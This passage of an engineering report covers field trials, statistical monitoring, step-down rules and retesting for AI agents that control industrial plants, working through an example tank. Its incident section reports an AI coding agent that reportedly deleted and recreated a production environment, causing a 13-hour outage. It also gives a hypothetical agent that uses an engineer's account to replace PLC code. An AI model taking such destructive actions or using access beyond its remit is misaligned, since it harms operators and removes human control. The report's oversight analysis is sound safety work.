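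Operators also learn during a trial. Google's operators learned from its recommendation system to spread the cooling load across more equipment, and staff at ENEOS Materials said that people can gain know-how by watching the AI's valve moves. If the usual control improves as a result, comparing the trial with the previous year attributes to the agent savings that people could now achieve without it. Alternating days between the agent and the usual control avoids that mistake, but it may understate how much the agent's arrival improved the plant. The measured savings also depend on how well the usual controls are tuned. Luo and colleagues report that engineers retuned them at both sites before the trial, so the savings would probably be larger at an average site.

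Alternating single tanks would not work well in the example plant. If the agent controls tank 7 but not tank 8, its steam use changes the boiler pressure for both, so part of its effect appears in the results of tank 8, the tank used for comparison. It would be better to alternate all the tanks that share a boiler together. Engineers should also toss a coin to decide which day in each pair the agent runs, in case feed deliveries follow a two-day cycle.

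A longer trial can detect a smaller saving. If the difference in steam use between paired days has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, 45 pairs give a standard error of 8/√45 ≈ 1.2 points and a 95% range of about ±2.4 points. Ninety days would therefore be enough to confirm a saving of 5% but not one of 1%. Checking the result five times during the trial and stopping at the first significant difference raises the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist from 5% to about 14%.

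Alternation can't reveal slow effects, such as extra valve wear that only matters after two years. It also requires a handover every day, which is risky. Excluding the hours around each handover makes the comparison of steam use fairer, but any failures in those hours still have to be counted.

### What field trials have found

#### Cooling for data centres and buildings

Google's AI system began by recommending actions in 2016 and had moved to direct control by 2018. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were uncertain or that broke a safety limit, and sent the best remaining ones to the data centre, where local software checked them again. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, which returned the data centre to its ordinary control rules.

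Gamble and Gao reported a 12% improvement in the energy needed per unit of cooling when direct AI control began, rising to around 30% over nine months. They compared this with performance before AI control, so the weather, equipment changes and operator learning could all have contributed. One operator praised the system for exploiting cold winter weather. This is a useful ability, but it makes the savings depend on the season. Gamble and Gao did not report how often operators or the automatic safeguards ended AI control.

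The trials by Luo and colleagues followed from this work and used a similar algorithm. With the fairer comparison, the savings were 9% at a university campus and 13% at a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller broke limits on sensor readings about as often as the usual controls did. It saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because equipment near full capacity leaves few choices. The savings also grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues couldn't separate the possible effects of better learning, software fixes and cooler autumn weather.

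*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It doesn't count the data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the system may have used predictive control, which chooses actions from a forecast.

#### A distillation column in Japan

The 35-day field test at ENEOS Materials, then part of the chemical company JSR, came at the end of a year-and-a-half project. Yokogawa reported that the column needed monitoring but "basically, no human intervention". The existing interlocks stayed in place, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

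Over the following year, outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and Yokogawa reported no problems. But it published no comparison over matched periods to support the 40% saving in steam. Weather is unlikely to explain all of a saving that large, especially over a full year, but the exact figure is uncertain.

Yokogawa's accounts also differ on which version of the AI produced the year's record. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same control model could stay in use after maintenance changed the plant. The later case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after that maintenance. Both accounts can be true if the old model would still have worked, but in that case the second version produced most of the year's record, and the first version's record covers only 35 days.

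#### The Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger deployment at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents control acid gas removal there. In this process, a liquid containing chemicals called amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then heats the liquid to drive off these gases so that the plant can reuse the liquid. Circulating more liquid than necessary wastes steam and pumping power, but circulating too little leaves the natural gas impure.

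Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it and evaluated their reliability. The engineers then introduced the agents in three phases, optimising more sections in each, until the agents controlled the core of the process. They connected the agents to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the simulator tests covered a wide range of disturbances and the agents' behaviour near operating limits, but gives no source for this.

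The initial results were a 10–15% reduction in amine and steam use and around 5% in power use. Yokogawa also reported a steadier process and a significant decrease in manual interventions, despite changes in the weather. These are plausible figures for a process that operators may have run with a generous margin. However, Yokogawa described them as initial results from a deployment still under detailed evaluation, and left out most of what an engineer would need to judge them:

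- The baseline is missing, so the comparison could be with manual control, with conventional automation or with a different season.
- Yokogawa gave neither the length of the measured period nor the dates of the three phases.
- There is no count of failures, overrides or returns to ordinary control, and no figure for the decrease in manual interventions.
- The number of agents, the range in which they may act and the way they coordinate are also unpublished.

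The release doesn't make clear whether "amine usage" means the liquid in circulation or the fresh chemical that replaces losses. Yokogawa does not appear to have published the completed evaluation. In *Yokogawa showcases AI-enabled autonomous technologies at ADIPEC*, published a year later, Waters described the company's work in the Middle East, including alarm software, robots and a new centre for AI and cybersecurity, but gave no results from Fadhili. The deployment is good evidence that reinforcement-learning agents can run a core process at a large gas plant, but it is weak evidence of how much they save and doesn't show how often they fail.

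#### Recent trials and language-model agents

A less flattering result comes from *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which compared a learned controller with ordinary rules in simulation and then on the real equipment:

| | Simulation, rules → learned | Real system, rules → learned |
|---|---|---|
| Length of test | 90 days | 3 days |
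| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 → 7.2 | 8.3 → 8.6 |
| Security of supply (°C, lower is better) | 1.1 → 0.9 | 1.1 → 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% → 72.1% | 74.7% → 72.4% |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 → 242 | 280 → 276 |

The controller beat the rules on all four measures in simulation, but only on emissions in the real system, even though engineers had calibrated the simulation. It also switched its energy storage frequently between charging and discharging. The three-day test was too short to tell whether the controller or the conditions caused the weaker results, but it showed that the simulated savings would not automatically carry over to the real system.

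Other trials are even smaller. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports that a learned scheduler improved production time, energy use and the balance between two lines in a factory that makes parts for lift doors. The pilot order consisted of five workpieces. A trial of this size is reasonable evidence that the scheduler can run real robots, but it can't show how well the scheduler would perform in a week with many problems.

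Language-model agents have even less of a record in running plants. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on site, but only on simulated temperature control. Other closed-loop experiments used simulated plants, a pair of small heaters or a laboratory conveyor. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a language-model agent changed setpoints in a running production plant without approval. Such agents may well be running somewhere, but a plant owner can't use unpublished results as evidence that they are safe.

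### How long a clean trial has to run

Suppose the tank's agent completes its trial without a failure, which here means a spoiled batch or a trip that the agent caused. If failures occur at a constant average rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

$$P(\text{no failure})=e^{-\lambda T}$$

A rate so high that a clean trial would have had less than a 5% chance is one that engineers can reasonably rule out. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

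$$\lambda_{\text{max}}=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

| Clean running time | Rules out failure rates above about |
|---|---|
| 35 days (840 hours), as in the first test at ENEOS Materials | One every 12 days |
| 90 days (2,160 hours) | One a month |
| 1 year (8,766 hours) | One every four months |
| 30 years (263,000 hours) | One every ten years |

An agent that spoils a batch every five weeks on average could therefore still complete a 90-day trial without a failure. The earlier calculation for the tank's trip assumed that the tank would overheat once in ten years without it. To show from operation alone that the agent causes overheating less often than that, the plant would need 263,000 hours of operation without the agent causing overheating, which is 30 years for one plant or one year for 30 comparable plants. A single failure would raise the requirement from 30 years to about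 47, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74.

Alternating the agent with the usual control measures savings most fairly, but it halves the evidence about failures. In a 90-day trial on alternate days, the agent runs the tank for only 45 days, and the trial rules out only failure rates above one every 15 days.

#### When the formula doesn't apply

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but plants have seasons, start-ups and ageing equipment. An agent that fails once a fortnight when the feed is very cold, and never otherwise, will show no failures in a summer trial. Engineers can reduce this problem by counting hours separately for each condition, but each count will be smaller.

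It also assumes that the agent stays the same. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day, so no version ran for more than 24 hours. Daily retraining may be acceptable when other software enforces the system's limits, but three months of such operation can't be treated as the record of one agent. A language-model agent changes with every new model or set of instructions, and a developer may withdraw a model after a year, long before anyone could collect a 30-year record.

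Results can be pooled across plants only if the plants are comparable and fail independently. Twenty tanks running for 90 days without a failure provide almost five tank-years of evidence, which would rule out a failure rate higher than one per tank every 20 months or so. For the plant as a whole, the bound is still one failure a month, because twenty tanks have twenty times as many chances to fail. If all twenty agents share a model and its mistakes, the evidence is closer to what a single tank would provide.

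Finding thirty comparable plants is now plausible, at least for small learned controllers. Yokogawa began selling a version of its main control system with AI functions as standard on 19 November 2026, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). But customers would have to share their running hours and all their failures, and agree on what counts as a failure.

#### Getting an answer sooner

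Near misses happen more often than failures, so a trial can measure them sooner. Suppose the tank can overheat badly only by first passing 83 °C, and that it did so three times in 90 days of agent control. With three events, the 95% upper bound is 7.75 per 90 days, or about 31 a year. Engineers then run 1,000 realistic fault tests in a simulator, each starting at 83 °C, and the alarms, the operator and the fallback keep the tank safe every time. This bounds the chance of a failure after a near miss at 0.3%, and

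$$31\ \text{per year}\times 0.003\approx 0.09\ \text{per year}$$

The resulting failure rate is less than one in ten years, and showing this takes three months of operation instead of thirty years. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. The method is much faster because engineers no longer have to wait for faults to occur on their own, but it depends on the simulator and on every failure giving the same early sign. A temperature sensor stuck at 80 °C would never register a near miss, so engineers have to analyse such faults separately.

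Engineers can also run some fault tests on the live tank. They can freeze the agent's copy of the laboratory result or cut the agent's connection while the operators still see the true values. They would not stop the feed pump on a full tank to test the agent.

Prior evidence can shorten the trial as well. If engineers describe what they believed beforehand as equivalent to *T*₀ clean hours, the bound becomes

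$$\lambda_{\text{max}}\approx\frac{3}{T_0+T}$$

Evidence worth 20 clean years would leave 10 to collect, so the length of the trial depends on *T*₀. A vendor may argue that its controller has run for years elsewhere, while the plant's engineers may reply that distillation columns and stirred tanks behave differently. One compromise is to discount experience from other plants, for instance by counting ten years as two. The discount is a judgement, so the people who choose it should do so before they see the trial's results, and preferably should not be selling the agent.

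### A trial for the example tank

The trial can use planned events at each level of authority to test whether people keep control, whether they can reconstruct the agent's decisions, and whether the tank settles. Steam savings and failure counts don't directly measure these.

To test control, a supervising engineer occasionally enters a wrong but harmless decision through the agent's account. For example, the engineer raises the setpoint by 0.5 °C just after the laboratory has reported overcooked product, which calls for a lower setpoint. The drill is timed until an operator has reversed the change and the tank has responded. The limit is 20 minutes, because a tank at 88 °C would spoil its product in 30. Operators know that these drills happen, but not when.

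To test transparency, an engineer who was not on shift picks 60 of the agent's decisions at random and tries to reconstruct each one from the records alone. If the engineer can reconstruct all 60, then probably fewer than about 5% of the agent's decisions can't be reconstructed.

To test stability, operators let colder feed into the tank for two hours and watch the tank for at least four more. They need that long because an overcorrecting agent causes swings in this tank that last about an hour each. They repeat the test on other days under the usual control.

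| Level of authority | Intervention | Reconstruction | Settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Operators reject planted bad advice before entering it | 60 of 60 recommendations, with the operator's answer to each | As fast as under the usual control when operators follow the advice |
| Closed loop, 79–81 °C | 20 of 20 planted moves reversed within 20 minutes | 60 of 60 decisions, and every blocked request | Swings shrink after each of 10 disturbances |
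| Closed loop, 78–82 °C | The same, with half the drills at night | The same, by an engineer from another site | The same, including with the coldest feed of the year |
| Closed loop on five tanks with one boiler | The same, with wrong moves on two tanks at once | Engineers can trace a change on one tank to its cause on another | All five temperatures and the steam pressure settle |

Twenty drills without a late response show only that fewer than about 14% of responses would be late, so engineers should keep running drills at every level and combine the results where conditions are similar. The table omits shadow mode because the agent has no effects to reverse in that mode.

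Some events should test control, transparency and stability together. For example, the operators could admit cold feed on a day when the agent's laboratory link is frozen. One person would have to notice the problem, take over and steady the tank, and another would have to work out the next day what the agent did. The event counts as a pass only if all three parts succeed. If each part succeeds 95% of the time and they are independent, all three succeed 86% of the time.

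Separate tests would also hide cases where one measure improves while another gets worse. An agent that corrects more often may settle the tank sooner but leave operators less time to reverse a bad move. Sending every decision for approval gives them more time in theory, until the queue grows so long that drills start to fail at night. If the agent passes at 79–81 °C but intervention times double at 78–82 °C, it should return to the narrower range, even if it saves more steam in the wider one.

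## Monitoring the agent and withdrawing authority

A successful trial is evidence about one version of the agent, on a plant in a particular condition, with operators who are still paying close attention. All of these change afterwards. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, warns that a model trained on last year's process can quietly get worse as equipment ages, while its recommendations still look confident. Suppose the tank's agent has completed its trial and now chooses setpoints from 78 to 82 °C by itself. Several kinds of change could make that authority too generous:

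| Change | Example on the tank | Early sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment ages | Scale builds up in the steam jacket | The valve is further open than the simulation predicts | Clean the jacket, and keep the agent at 79–81 °C until then |
| Products or sensors change | A new feed gives off more heat, or a new sensor reads 0.5 °C high | Prediction error jumps on the day of the change | Use advisory mode until the agent passes its tests under the new conditions |
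| The supplier updates the model | The new version makes larger corrections | The same recorded inputs lead to different setpoints | Return to the old version and test the new one away from the plant |
| People get used to the agent | Operators approve requests within seconds | Operators miss errors that engineers planted | Send fewer requests and rotate the reviewers |

Because the PI controller hides the effect of scale on the temperature, engineers should also compare the predicted valve opening with the real one. Suppose the two normally differ by about 2 percentage points in either direction, and scale then opens the real valve by 1 extra point. A single comparison can't show this shift. The agent's reviews provide 144 comparisons a day, but readings taken close together share the same weather and feed, so a day's comparisons may be only as informative as 12 independent ones. After three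 days, the standard error of the average is 2/√36 ≈ 0.33 points, so the shift is about three standard errors. Operators would probably take much longer to notice, since they have no reason to override anything while the tank stays at 80 °C.

### Measures worth watching

No single measure shows whether an agent is getting worse, because each can change for harmless reasons too:

| Measure that rises | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation |
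|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The agent's decisions are worse | A new operator is more cautious |
| Actions blocked by software | The agent misunderstands the plant | An engineer tightened a limit |
| Escalations to a person | The agent keeps meeting unfamiliar conditions | New instructions tell it to ask more often |
| Time within 0.5 °C of the 78 or 82 °C limit | The limit is hiding a growing error | The best setpoint has moved with the season |
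| Settling time after a disturbance | The agent corrects too strongly or too late | The disturbances are larger than before |
| Prediction error | The plant no longer matches the simulation | A sensor needs calibration |

A fall in the number of blocked actions can also be a warning. If it drops to zero, the agent may have improved or the blocking software may have stopped working. Engineers can check that the software still works by sending a forbidden request through a test account once a week.

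*Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) adds measures of the software itself, such as how often the agent retries a step, how often it sends a badly formed command, and how long its slowest answers take. Slow answers matter because corrections based on older data are more likely to make conditions in the tank swing.

They also suggest tracking the "Stochastic Tax", the recurring cost of keeping an unpredictable agent within bounds. It is the total cost of evaluation, monitoring, retries, escalations, retesting, delays, computation and security, divided by the number of completed tasks. If these cost €720 a day for the twenty tank agents, which make 2,880 decisions a day, the tax is €0.25 per decision. Steam savings of €1,000 a day, or €0.35 per decision, would cover it. If frequent model updates raised the cost to €1,080 a day, the agents would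 cost more than they saved, and the plant could withdraw their authority even though nothing had gone wrong.

### Why fewer overrides can be bad news

Consider an agent that makes 200 decisions a day, somewhat more than a tank's agent. Operators review them all and override 1%, or about two a day. Ignoring good decisions that they reject by mistake, the number of overrides is the number of bad decisions multiplied by the share that reviewers catch. If overrides fall to one a day, there are two very different explanations:

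| | Bad decisions a day | Share caught | Overrides a day | Bad decisions missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 2.5 | 80% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Better agent | 1.25 | 80% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Less attentive reviewers | 2.5 | 40% | 1 | 1.5 |

The last two cases have the same override rate, but reviewers miss six times as many bad decisions in the last one. Engineers can tell the cases apart by planting errors, because they know how many they planted. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors will find about 16 out of 20 planted ones, and reviewers who catch 40% will find about 8. The engineers could treat a score of 12 or fewer as a sign of inattention, which would wrongly flag attentive reviewers only 3% of the time and miss inattentive ones only 2% of the time.

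If each operator receives four planted errors a month, five operators would produce a result in one month. This pooled result could hide one tired reviewer among four good ones, but checking each operator separately would take five months. The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, because an obvious error, such as a setpoint of 176 °C, would test only whether the reviewer was paying any attention. Engineers should therefore base them on mistakes the agent has made.

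### A control chart for overrides

A control chart plots a measure over time and flags any movement larger than chance would normally explain. It is the main tool of statistical process control, which CISA suggests using to find outliers in a maintenance model's predictions. Control charts also work for monitoring overrides.

If overrides are independent and average two a day, the number on a given day roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.4. A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, at 2 + 3 × 1.4 = 6.2, so the alarm sounds at 7 or more. The chance of this on a normal day is

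$$P(X\ge 7)=1-\sum_{x=0}^{6}\frac{e^{-2}\,2^x}{x!}\approx 0.0045$$

A false alarm therefore occurs about once in 1/0.0045 ≈ 220 days. If the override rate rises to 3%, the average becomes six a day, the chance of 7 or more rises to 39%, and the alarm sounds after about two and a half days on average. Changing the limit trades false alarms against speed:

| Alarm at | False alarm about every | Average time to detect 2% | Average time to detect 3% |
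|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 60 days | 4.7 days | 1.8 days |
| **7 or more** | **220 days** | **9 days** | **2.5 days** |
| 8 or more | 910 days | 20 days | 3.9 days |

The daily chart is slow to detect small increases. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, the alarm at 7 takes about 30 days to sound. An alarm on the weekly total, set at 22 or more, takes about 16 days and sounds falsely about once in eight months. Using both charts detects large changes quickly and small ones reasonably soon.

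CISA advises owners to compare the number of false positives with the number of true ones. If the agent gets worse once a year, the daily chart will produce one true alarm and about 1.7 false ones a year, so just over a third of its alarms will be real. Twenty such agents would produce a false alarm every 11 days. That rate is manageable if an alarm leads to a cautious change of mode and an investigation, but not if it shuts down the tank.

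Overrides may not be independent, though. Suppose operators override three decisions a day in cold weather and one in mild weather, and cold and mild days are equally common. The average is still two, but a false alarm comes every 60 days instead of every 220. Separate charts for cold and mild days would solve this.

The daily chart can't detect a fall in overrides, because about one normal day in seven has none. The engineers can instead watch the monthly total, which is normally about 60. If it drops below 40, they should plant more errors to find out why.

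### Stepping down

Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on the results. CISA tells owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when an AI system's output falls below performance or safety requirements. It also asks them to include procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI in the plant's existing safety and incident plans. It doesn't suggest numerical thresholds, so each plant has to choose its own.

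Hydari and colleagues propose a traffic-light scheme for business agents that would also suit the tank. Green actions, which are reversible and have little impact, can run without approval. Yellow actions can run within registered limits; otherwise the agent may only propose them. Red actions need a person's authorisation by default. On the tank, a shift report would be green, a setpoint change yellow and new control code red. When a measure crosses its threshold, software can reduce the agent's autonomy, switch to a more reliable model, or stop the agent until engineers have revalidated it. Switching models mid-problem is sensible only if the second model has passed the same plant tests. These proposals are sensible but unproven, since the paper presents no experiment.

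For the tank, the rules could be:

| Trigger | Change of mode |
|---|---|
| The daily or weekly override chart sounds an alarm | Closed loop to advisory |
| The valve opening differs from its prediction by more than three standard errors over three days | Closed loop to advisory |
| Reviewers catch 12 or fewer of 20 planted errors | Closed loop at 79–81 °C, with fewer requests |
| In advisory mode, the agent proposes a setpoint that would have spoiled a batch | Advisory to fallback controller |
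| Temperature swings grow, the model version is not the approved one, or software can't write the decision record | Any mode to fallback controller |

The rule for missed errors doesn't switch the agent to advisory mode, because the tank would then depend more on the reviewers who had just failed the test.

Advisory mode also needs enough operators to review the recommendations. If a bad update affects all twenty agents, putting them all in advisory mode would produce 120 recommendations an hour. One operator who can review 15 an hour can handle only two tanks, so the other eighteen should go straight to the fallback controller, which returns their setpoints to 80 °C.

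#### Stopping in the middle of an action

Withdrawing authority may be dangerous if the agent is halfway through a physical procedure. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) makes this point about industrial robots and recommends that engineers define approved exit states in advance. A robot holding a heavy part, for example, shouldn't just let go. Existing standards for machine states and batch processes may already define some of these states, but engineers need to check that they cover everything the agent can do.

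If the agent is only changing the tank from 80 to 81 °C, withdrawing its authority needs no special exit. But if it is running a cleaning procedure and has opened the drain, freezing every valve would empty the tank. The approved exit might be to close the drain, shut off the steam and alert the operator. Ordinary software should do this, since the agent no longer has authority. Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing authority at random moments and comparing the result with the plan. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator, because an old command waiting in a queue could still run after the stop button has changed the screen.

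#### Who may restore authority

Reducing authority should be easier than restoring it. The consultancy Gartner (2026) recommends a secure override that only authorised operators can use, which makes sense because an intruder could otherwise use it to disrupt production. At the example plant, every operator on shift should have that authorisation and be able to step an agent down without asking a manager. This will cause some unnecessary step-downs, but they do little harm because the inner loop keeps running.

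The agent should regain its authority only when the process engineer responsible for the tank and the shift supervisor both agree. The people who built or sold the agent can provide evidence but shouldn't have the deciding vote. Normally, the engineers should first find the cause of the alarm and show that the agent now passes a test for it. Since more than half of the chart's alarms may be false, they also need a rule for when to restore authority if they find no cause.

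Without a rule for restoring authority, the agent could switch back and forth between modes. Suppose its override rate has doubled to 2%, so the daily alarm sounds every nine days on average. If someone restores its authority the morning after each alarm, the agent will lose it again about 40 times a year. To prevent this, the plant could first require ten days in advisory mode with no more than 25 rejections in total. If the normal rejection rate in advisory mode is also 1%, a healthy agent would average 20 rejections and pass 89% of the time. An agent with a 2% rate would average 40 and pass less than 1% of the time.

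This is hysteresis again, with a stricter threshold for going up than for going down. The ten-day wait must never delay a step down. If an agent steps down twice within 30 days of normal operation, it should also repeat its full tests, because otherwise a borderline agent can take up too much of people's time.

### Retesting after an update

Instructions that worked reliably may produce different behaviour after a supplier's update, even if nobody at the plant touches the agent. Hydari and colleagues call this dependency drift. A plant should fix the exact model version where it can. If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, software can also send it the same 20 recorded situations every morning and alert an engineer if the answers change more than usual. CISA advises owners to require vendors to disclose signs that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and to let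 operators turn AI features off.

Before an update reaches the plant, engineers can run it on a "golden" set, a fixed collection of important and unusual cases with known acceptable answers. Hydari and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's steps as well as its final answers, so that engineers can see where its behaviour changed. Suppose the set has 500 cases and the old version fails about five. A new version with three times the error rate would fail about 15. If the engineers reject any version that fails 11 or more, they would catch the worse version 88% of the time and wrongly reject one as good as the old version about 1% of the time. The control chart also needs about 500 decisions to detect such a rise (two and a half days at 200 a day), but those decisions affect the real plant.

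A golden set only tests single decisions, so it can't show whether a series of corrections will make the tank swing. Larger changes therefore need more:

| Change | Retest before normal use |
|---|---|
| Wording of reports or screens | Replay recorded decisions and confirm that the commands are unchanged |
| The agent's instructions | Golden set, then a few simulated runs of every fault |
| Retraining on new plant data | Golden set, then all 300 simulated fault tests |
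| New model version | The same, plus tests with the real PLC, a week in shadow mode and a start at 79–81 °C |
| New tool or wider operating range | New hazard analysis, then the full sequence of tests and trials |
| New sensor, feed or equipment, with the agent unchanged | Update the simulation and safety filter, then repeat the affected fault tests |

Changes to the instructions need more testing than their size suggests. Hydari and colleagues describe how teams keep adding short instructions to fix individual problems until nobody can safely edit the whole text. The tank's agent might end up with "ignore old laboratory results", "respond quickly to overcooked product" and "never wait more than two reviews", which conflict when the laboratory link freezes. Hydari and colleagues propose moving some rules into ordinary software. A program that rejects any laboratory result more than 15 minutes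 old needs careful testing once, and replacing the language model doesn't change how the program applies the rule.

If one agent uses another's output, engineers may have to retest both when either one changes. In an insurance workflow described first-hand in the paper, specialised agents handled car, home and life policies in sequence, and a change to one step could require revalidating the whole chain. The same would apply if tank 7's agent relied on messages from tank 6's agent.

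How often to retrain is less clear. CISA recommends continuously refining models with new plant data, and ISACA recommends retraining on a fixed schedule. Both call for continuing checks. However, each retraining creates a slightly different agent with no operating record of its own. For the tank, it seems better to check for drift on a schedule and retrain only when the prediction error shows that it is necessary. A plant whose feed changes every week might reasonably choose otherwise if it can automate the tests.

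Engineers should also install an update on one tank before the others. If the update tripled the error rate, an agent that makes 200 decisions a day would cause about 10 extra overrides before its chart triggered an alarm. Twenty such agents updated at once would cause about 80 extra overrides on the first day. The plant also needs a complete copy of the previous setup, including the model, instructions and tool permissions, so that it can go back if the new version fails. But going back won't help if a change in the plant caused the problem.

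### When an agent has caused an outage

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an AI agent disrupting a running industrial plant, but this is only weak evidence that such agents are safe. The IEEE Computer Society describes most industrial deployments as being at an early stage, so few agents have had the authority to cause an outage. Companies may also keep such incidents private. Gartner predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028.

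The closest well-documented case in a live system comes from cloud computing. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending stopped working in one region. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputes this account and blames user error in the form of a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual action. It adds that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

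The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records both versions. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) also relies on the Financial Times, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. The newspaper's sources described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls that claim "entirely false".

The two accounts differ over who was to blame but support much the same safeguard. According to The Stack, Amazon said the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. If the agent's own permissions had not allowed it to delete a production environment, its decision to delete one would have had no effect. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems. A reviewer would probably have stopped the deletion if the request had stated it plainly, but might not have if asked only to approve general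 access.

A control chart would not have prevented this outage, because charts detect gradual deterioration and a single action was enough to cause it. Permissions have to prevent rare, destructive actions like this one. A practised rollback might have shortened the 13-hour outage. On the tank, the equivalent would be an agent that used an engineer's account to delete the PLC's program and install a new one, just to fix a tuning problem. The temperature loop would stop in the meantime. This is a red action under the traffic-light scheme, so software should block it until an engineer has approved that particular change.

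Rollback can fail when hardware is damaged, because a saved program needs a working controller to run on. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) describes how hardware was accidentally destroyed while researchers at the security company Forescout were using Claude to help adapt an attack from one PLC model to another. The researchers had to give the AI significant guidance, and the test did not involve a running plant, so the case is weak evidence of how an autonomous agent would behave. Even so, a plant that relies on rollback needs a spare PLC and someone on shift who can install it.
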